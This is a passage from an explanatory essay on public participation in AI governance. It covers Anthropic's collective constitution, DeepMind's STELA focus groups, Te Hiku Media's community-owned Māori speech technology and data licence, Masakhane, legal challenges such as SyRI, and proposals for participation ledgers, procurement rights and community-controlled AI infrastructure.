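Google DeepMind researchers started with people whom chatbots might particularly harm. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino or Latina people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each participant received $150.

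Experts on abuse against each group suggested themes, and the researchers used a language model to generate conversations about those themes. They then picked conversations that were neither obviously harmless nor very offensive. Participants had some influence over the agenda, because each group was asked in its first session what was missing, and the researchers added those themes to the second.

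In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a scholarship and mentioned having five years of work experience. The chatbot replied that the user no longer counted as underprivileged. One participant worried that this answer could discourage someone from continuing their education. In the African American group, a participant found the chatbot's explanation of the digital divide only partly correct because it omitted that state governments provide worse services to Black schools. An ordinary test for insults would have flagged neither answer.

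The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for Claude, Sparrow (an earlier DeepMind chatbot) and Meta's Llama 2. About 21 per cent of the themes in the STELA rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4 per cent for Sparrow and none for the other two. Preventing harm accounted for 11 per cent of the STELA themes and between 31 and 73 per cent of the developers'. The participants did not raise human rights or existential risk. This is weak evidence that they did not care about these issues, since the conversations they discussed were chosen to illustrate offensive speech.

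STELA grouped people by one characteristic at a time, so a Black woman might have joined either the women's group or the African American group. The sample was also too small to divide further. Discussion still brought out a difference among women that the recruitment categories had left out, when participants in the women's group criticised an answer about the gender pay gap for ignoring women who cannot or do not want to have children.

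The study produced a list of rules, but Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on them, and Google DeepMind did not commit to adopting them. The study therefore offered participants less chance to influence a product than Anthropic or OpenAI did, but a much better opportunity to explain their views.

### A representative sample or the people most harmed?

Anthropic considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided that a representative sample of Americans was a reasonable and manageable first step. The choice was defensible because members of those groups tend to be AI professionals, whose lives may have little in common with those of people facing eviction. A representative sample also spares the organisers from deciding in advance whose suffering matters most, and gives the result a stronger claim to represent the public.

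However, the consensus formula gives small groups very little influence. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and has about ten members among the 1,002 participants, split evenly between the two opinion groups. If all ten oppose a statement that everyone else supports, its consensus score is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, and it passes easily. If all ten badly need a rule that 60 per cent of the others support, its score is about 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, and it fails. The formula protects a large minority that votes differently on many subjects, but it does little for a small group that agrees with other participants on almost everything except a rule that could harm it.

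The organisers could count those ten as a group of their own. If none of them agreed with a statement, its score would be zero, so they would have a veto. But other groups would then want a veto too, possibly including groups united by hostility to other people. Each extra group also makes agreement harder. If three groups each support a statement at 85 per cent, its score is only 0.61, below Anthropic's cut-off.

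Huang and colleagues included starting statements about prioritising marginalised communities and correcting historical injustices, but neither is among the public constitution's final 75 principles. The constitution also leaves out a participant's proposal that AI should *not* learn principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, which had low overall agreement. However, the public supported a principle on disability that Anthropic's employees had not written. A majority may well support a minority's needs when it notices them and nobody objects.

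People who cannot vote in such an exercise can fare worse. Anthropic's standard constitution contained three principles about not offending people from non-Western backgrounds, and a fourth about people from less industrialised, rich or capitalistic countries. The public constitution has no equivalent, although the organisers had offered a statement on respect for non-Western perspectives. Only Americans voted, although people in many countries use such models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but also as a kind of majority rule.

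The representative sample and the STELA groups both wanted more impartiality than Anthropic's constitution asked for. Because different people reached this conclusion by different methods, it is good evidence that developers had missed something. But the two groups wanted different kinds of impartiality. The public constitution asks for balanced information that reflects all sides. Participants in STELA wanted chatbots not to treat one culture as the norm, and to include facts such as the unequal treatment of Black schools. A model trained to give two sides of every question might meet the first demand but not the second.

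A developer could use a large sample to test whether a default is broadly acceptable, and ask people at particular risk to describe harms and object to a draft before it takes effect. The company could then publish its answer to each objection. A group of ten would still lose most votes, but the published answers would show that it had not consented.

### Why companies ask, and why critics doubt them

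Companies give reasons for public input besides improving their products. Anthropic admitted that its employees had an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values. An Anthropic policy memo adds that a written public constitution would disclose those values in plain language and could help tailor models to particular communities. OpenAI says it invests in public feedback to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the public needs a say because generative AI will influence how people work and communicate on a very large scale.

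Critics who draw on intersectional feminism object that participants' influence is too narrow. Participants in these exercises could influence how a model answers, but not whether to build it, which data to use or who could buy it. Suresh and colleagues also criticise keeping only statements with high agreement, because the developer still decides what counts as common ground. Huang and colleagues recognised part of this problem and warned that their method could distract from public input into a company's governance.

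People often disagree when the interests of the powerful and the powerless conflict. Nelson (2026) points out in *What Do We Want From AI?* that what benefits managers may harm workers, so people agree on AI ethics only "on the tamest of terms". In Anthropic's exercise, the two opinion groups disagreed over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the organisers left both statements out of the constitution. But the model still has to respond when a landlord asks for help removing a tenant. If the constitution doesn't cover such conflicts, the response will depend on other principles and on training choices that nobody voted on.

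Researchers have also objected to giving everyone one set of values. *CALMA* (2025) cites PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people, as evidence that different groups want different things from language models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed the same data and concluded that combining these preferences into a single reward can erase minority views. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that any single target harms some of the communities outside it, for example by reducing complex identities to stereotypes. Haraway might have described a model that supposedly speaks from everyone's position at once as an example of the god trick.

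OpenAI's approach is to let users personalise their chatbots, and it is considering several sets of defaults. This would help a user who dislikes the standard tone, but not a housing applicant whose application is handled by an official using the chatbot, because the official could choose a setting that the applicant would hate.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* builds on the ethics of care, which the feminist political theorist Joan Tronto helped to develop. In Tronto's account, caregivers need to find out how the people they care for respond. Applying this idea would require a developer to return to the same communities after releasing a model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each described a single round of input. The institute presents its approach as a complement to technical safeguards. The approach would be much harder to apply to a billion users than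 to the patients of one clinic.

Even so, a single round of public input can improve a rule, as it probably did with the disability principle. But a company is participation-washing if it cites that round as approval for decisions it never put to the public.

### Newer exercises inside and outside the companies

Companies have continued to ask people what they think about AI. Anthropic has surveyed Americans for its Anthropic Public Record and used an AI tool to interview 81,000 Claude users around the world. The survey found that most Americans want accountability from AI companies, with little difference between political parties. Anthropic ran both studies, and neither let participants vote on Claude's rules. The interviews also left out people who are affected by Claude but don't use it.

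There is little record of such input being put into practice. OpenAI also funded a set of experiments called Democratic Inputs to AI, which ran into shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and trouble combining views on divisive subjects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that leading companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique of Claude's 2026 constitution, argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. This criticism has some merit, but a vague or secret document would be even harder to debate.

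In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They modelled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody oversees the AI companies' body, whereas a government agency oversees the brokers' one. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, though a poll gives the public no means of securing such standards.

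Some campaigners don't want AI companies to control the process. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, launched a white paper in July 2026 calling for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. By September it was working on the assemblies' design. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

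Such an assembly could ask questions that the company exercises left out, including whether to build a more powerful model at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise argues that collective control should extend to a system's objectives and infrastructure. But random selection would give a small group only a few seats, so the organisers would have to decide whether to reserve places for people at particular risk. An assembly independent of governments would also have to persuade a developer to listen or find a government willing to compel it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could apply what their participants told them.

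## Community ownership, refusal and enforceable rights

Anthropic was free to ignore every principle that came out of its public exercise. People have firmer power over a system when the developer cannot take that power back. For example, they might own the data or the software, be able to refuse the system altogether, or hold a right they can enforce through a contract or in court.

### How Te Hiku Media taught computers Māori

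Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, which set it up in 1990 to keep te reo, the Māori language, alive. From 1867, the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat children who spoke te reo. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation.

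Te Hiku wanted to publish interviews with elders alongside transcripts, but few people knew te reo well enough to write them. Speech recognition software could do it, but developers train that software on recordings that have already been transcribed. To get recordings with matching text, Te Hiku asked people to record themselves reading prepared sentences that covered all the sounds of the language, which even learners could do. It offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings, and invited dance troupes and canoe-racing teams to compete. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. One contributor told the Pulitzer Center's reporter it was important that Te Hiku would look after the recordings while the speakers still owned them.

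*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data then grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, and that the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent on a test Te Hiku had designed.

One version of the model lost text whenever a second speaker joined a conversation. The engineers largely fixed this by training it on recordings of different speakers joined together, and the overall error rate fell. The language specialists then noticed that the new version mishandled a Far North pronunciation that earlier versions had transcribed correctly. Native speakers there often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but the spelling stays the same. The new version turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

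The team suspected that the problem came from the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, because an English "h" sound is usually written with the letter h. It held the model back until it had added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between the two languages. The error rate then fell further.

A developer that looked only at the overall error rate would have released the faulty version, which worked badly for the tribes that own the station. Te Hiku would not release a model until the language specialists were satisfied with it. Few participatory projects give anyone outside the engineering team that much influence over a model.

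### Guardianship and its limits

Te Hiku's work draws on Indigenous *data sovereignty*, a people's right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. The idea comes more from Indigenous self-determination than from feminism. Its history in New Zealand goes back to the colonial censuses, which officials used after wars and the confiscation of Māori land to track how well assimilation was working.

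In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scientist could follow FAIR and still publish data that the people it describes did not want to share.

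Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains the licence the station wrote for its data. Te Hiku acts as a guardian (*kaitiaki*) of the data rather than its owner, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology. A case from India in *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) supports this concern. Property developers reportedly make extensive use of the public land registry in the state of Karnataka, while critics say it disadvantages Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest, because official records often leave out their claims to land.

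Kukutai's *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024) reports that anyone connecting to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building their own collections of Māori language. Te Hiku has accepted similar limits itself. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets conditions for the use of Radio New Zealand's recordings, including that nobody makes money from access to them.

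But a contract binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. In 2022, no other organisation had used Te Hiku's data licence, and it was unclear how well Te Hiku could enforce it. Companies can also do without the licensed data. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) reports that ChatGPT already writes fluent standard te reo. The licence mainly protects material that companies cannot easily find elsewhere, such as recordings of elders speaking the Far North dialect. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports that Māori experts were still calling for stronger protections in June 2026.

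Ownership is also expensive. New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, its language platform (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). AI companies raise far more, but few communities could get even this much, and the programme lasts only seven years. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price and uses speech software from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wants Indigenous communities to own small computing centres that run on renewable energy (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). The researcher behind a separate Māori voice model wants three tribes to be its guardians, but IEEE Spectrum reports that a local company has donated the model's hosting and computing power for only a year.

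Smaller peoples can reuse some of this work. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the language is related to te reo, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings. The Makah language of North America has around a dozen speakers left and a very different structure, so the Makah may not be able to do the same.

Guardians may also refuse something their own people want. About 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North, and many of them might like to dictate messages in te reo on an ordinary phone. Jones expects Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large companies to make this possible. According to Waatea News' *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, has already worked with Google for several years on the pronunciation of place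 names, which millions of people will now hear. If Te Hiku refused to work with such a company, its tribes' members could at least raise this with the trustees who represent them, which Google's users cannot do.

### Masakhane's open research

Masakhane, the community that works on African-language translation, chose open research, nearly the opposite policy. Its founders started it at a machine learning conference in 2019 as an open-source project for people across the continent to work on together online. *Masakhane* (2020) begins its author list with a mathematical symbol that stands for the whole community, then names individuals in random order. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) had contributors from institutions including South Africa's parliament, a Nigerian college of dental technology and Google Research. Within about two years Masakhane had covered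 more than 38 languages, according to *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021). Like Te Hiku, Masakhane is community-led but did not come from feminism.

Openness helps explain this speed, since a student in Kampala can improve a dataset from Lagos without asking permission. But a company can also use the dataset without permission, so Masakhane gives up much of the power to refuse that Te Hiku tries to keep.

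The work has since attracted much larger funders. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. Its backers included Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British government, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). In May the hub launched LINGUA Africa with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and funded 26, or about 3 per cent. The projects cover over 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with more than 500 million speakers, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026).

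Each grant is worth $50,000 to $250,000, and some projects can also get up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services (HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026)). A project may build its software around these services and then be unable to afford them when the credits run out. Still, a team without a computer to train its model on gives up little independence by accepting the credits, and Chenai Chair, the hub's director, told Microsoft that researchers badly need the money and computing power.

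### When a community says no

Both organisations wanted their technology to exist, but the feminist scholar Alison Adam considered one she did not want. Aditi Pillai's Bot Populi essay *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* retells how Adam, in 1998, recalled the question of how a fighter plane would look different if a feminist had designed it. Adam's first instinct was to answer that "feminists do not design fighter planes". But she recognised that where people cannot meaningfully refuse, this answer amounts to giving up on politics, because somebody else will design the plane.

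Later feminists have tried to make refusal more useful. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, published in 2019 by Marika Cifor, Patricia Garcia and colleagues, pairs refusals with commitments to what they will do instead. GenderIT, a feminist site on internet policy, argues that some AI cannot be reformed, and that refusing to build or use it "may be the most feminist response". Its examples of what to reject include predictive policing and profiling.

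Not My AI, a project by Joana Varon of the Brazilian feminist organisation Coding Rights and the Chilean researcher Paz Peña, studied AI in Latin American public services. The first research question listed by APC, which supported the project, is why governments adopt these systems at all. One case was in the Argentine province of Salta, where in 2018 the governor promoted software, developed with Microsoft, that he said could predict years in advance which girls were likely to become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that its reported accuracy was inflated because the test data included near-copies of the training data. An engineer could correct that mistake, but feminists also objected to a government keeping a list of girls by name and predicting their pregnancies, however accurate the program was.

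A good objection stops a system only if someone is required to act on it. In Detroit, no one was required to act on objections to facial recognition, and the council renewed its contract for the technology. Dutch campaigners had more success against SyRI, government software that combined personal records to flag possible welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The campaigners won without the government's agreement or a seat on a committee, but they needed lawyers and a human rights treaty that Dutch courts apply.

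Te Hiku controls an archive that others want, so it can refuse them access. Housing benefit claimants have nothing comparable to withhold, so their refusal depends on the law, voters or a veto the council has agreed to.

A veto can also harm people who do not hold it. If a claimants' organisation blocked the council's fraud software, officials could still check applications by hand. But if it blocked the program that finds eligible people who never apply, those people, who probably do not belong to the organisation, would lose money they are entitled to. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when the system makes decisions about the veto's holders and others have a tolerable alternative. Where others would lose a service they need, the organisation might instead have a right to delay the system and demand a public answer, and the elected council would make the final decision.

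### A ledger of contributions

Participants can enforce a promise only if they can show what the organisers promised and whether the system changed. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a *participation ledger*, a record that computers can read and outsiders can audit. For the housing software, it might work like this:

1. Claimants report that the software keeps refusing people who work irregular shifts. The ledger records how the organisers recruited and paid them, and what they agreed to.
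2. Engineers turn the complaint into a test, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the pattern of shifts.
3. The engineers change the software. The ledger links this change to the complaint and stores the test results from before and after.
4. The council repeats the test on every new version.
5. If a version fails, the claimants' representatives use a *capability voucher* to pause automatic refusals.
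6. The claimants earn *participation credits*, which can lead to payment, while their test continues to catch faults.

The repeated test is the best part of the proposal because the council can rerun it in minutes after each update without calling everyone to another meeting.

A voucher is also narrower than a veto. It would let the claimants stop the software's automatic refusals without delaying its approvals. The council would still need to decide in advance who handles the paused cases and how long a pause may last.

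Mushkani based the ledger's design on documents from four urban projects, at least two of them from Mushkani's own research. These documents described participation mostly in prose, so an outsider could seldom connect a contribution to a particular change. One project had collected 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations. Mushkani checked that the ledger's format works and planned an evaluation, but did not test whether the ledger gives participants more influence.

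The ledger's design has several weaknesses. A voucher works only inside an organisation that has adopted it, and that organisation could later drop it. Claimants could pause the council's use of a general-purpose model but could not make the model's developer change it. The ledger keeps old entries when new ones are added, which helps auditors but conflicts with a participant's wish to withdraw. A list of benefit claimants who have complained about the council is also sensitive, so their names should stay out of the ledger. Paying people to catch faults could encourage them to write tests for trivial ones. Mushkani acknowledges that such schemes can lead to gaming, coercion and inequity.

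### A right to AI in public contracts

In *The urban right to AI*, a July 2026 dissertation, Mushkani connects participation to how cities buy software. Mushkani treats AI that affects public space as civic infrastructure, like a street. Residents would have a right to know when the city uses such a system, to take part with real power, to read documentation they can understand and to contest the results. The city would write matching clauses into its contracts, covering disclosure, auditor access, data handling, updates and an end date.

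Procurement is a sensible place to start, because a vendor that could ignore an advisory panel still wants the city's money. The US government used the same leverage when it restricted which language models its agencies could buy. The contract's end date may matter most, because the council then has to make the case for keeping the housing software, and claimants get another chance to object before it renews the contract. Without an end date, claimants who dislike the software have to campaign to remove it.

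A small town has much less bargaining power than a national government, and its vendor may not be able to promise auditors access to a model that belongs to another company. Several towns could buy software together and insist on common terms. But the contract would still be between the councils and the vendor, so a claimant could not usually sue if the vendor broke it, and a council that liked the software might choose not to sue. A local law that let claimants demand enforcement themselves would protect them better, though it would not cover software that private landlords buy.

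Residents may also disagree about what the contract should demand. In Mushkani's Montréal studies, participants who rated pictures of streets agreed more about some clearly visible qualities than about how inclusive a street was. Discussion narrowed some differences but did not remove them. A city that gave "the community" the power to stop a system would therefore need rules for deciding whose objection counts.

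### A feminist AI stack

Every arrangement so far leaves someone else in control of the chips and electricity. In October 2026, Pillai argued in Bot Populi that feminist AI in the Global South must address much more of the supply chain, including energy grids, cloud services and the ownership of computing power, as well as intellectual property rules and international trade law. Pillai returns to Adam's fighter plane because poorer countries face a similar dilemma. She argues that the infrastructure behind AI exploits them, but they are rarely in a position to refuse it completely.

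Engineers call the layers of technology that a product depends on *the stack*. If a women's organisation in Nairobi builds a chatbot on a rented model, better data and careful workshops will not protect the organisation when the owner raises the model's price or withdraws it. Scholz and Esposito (2026), who do not start from feminism, similarly write that democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack". They want workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions to take ownership one layer at a time.

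Trade law matters to feminists because it can limit how governments protect community control of data. New Zealand belongs to the CPTPP, a trade agreement that restricts when governments may require companies to store data locally or hand over source code. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that the agreement's digital trade rules posed a significant risk to Māori and that the Crown had not done enough to protect them. Te Hiku can still set the terms of its own licence, but the agreement restricts the laws New Zealand could pass to support those terms.

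Cost is the most obvious objection to the feminist stack. Most governments, let alone community groups, could not build a rival to the chipmaker TSMC. Even a small version of the stack is hard to build. *The (Im)possibility of Autonomous Feminist Infrastructures* describes researchers' attempt to build a prototype feminist server, and its title reflects their doubts about how independent such a server can be. Feminist groups that waited until they owned every layer would build nothing for decades.

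They don't need every layer for every purpose. A court in Buenos Aires runs AymurAI on its own computers, and a community with modest equipment can adapt a small model whose weights are public. The developer cannot take back a copy the community has already downloaded, although the community will have to do without the developer's future improvements. For large models, however, a group of governments might share a data centre or negotiate prices together.

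Public ownership would not necessarily give women control. A state that owned its own power stations, chips and models could still use them to score housing applicants or to predict which girls will become pregnant. These uses might even be harder to stop, because no foreign supplier could pull out under public pressure. A government that funds its own AI infrastructure should therefore give the people it affects a way to challenge how officials use it, such as the right to sue that campaigners used against SyRI.
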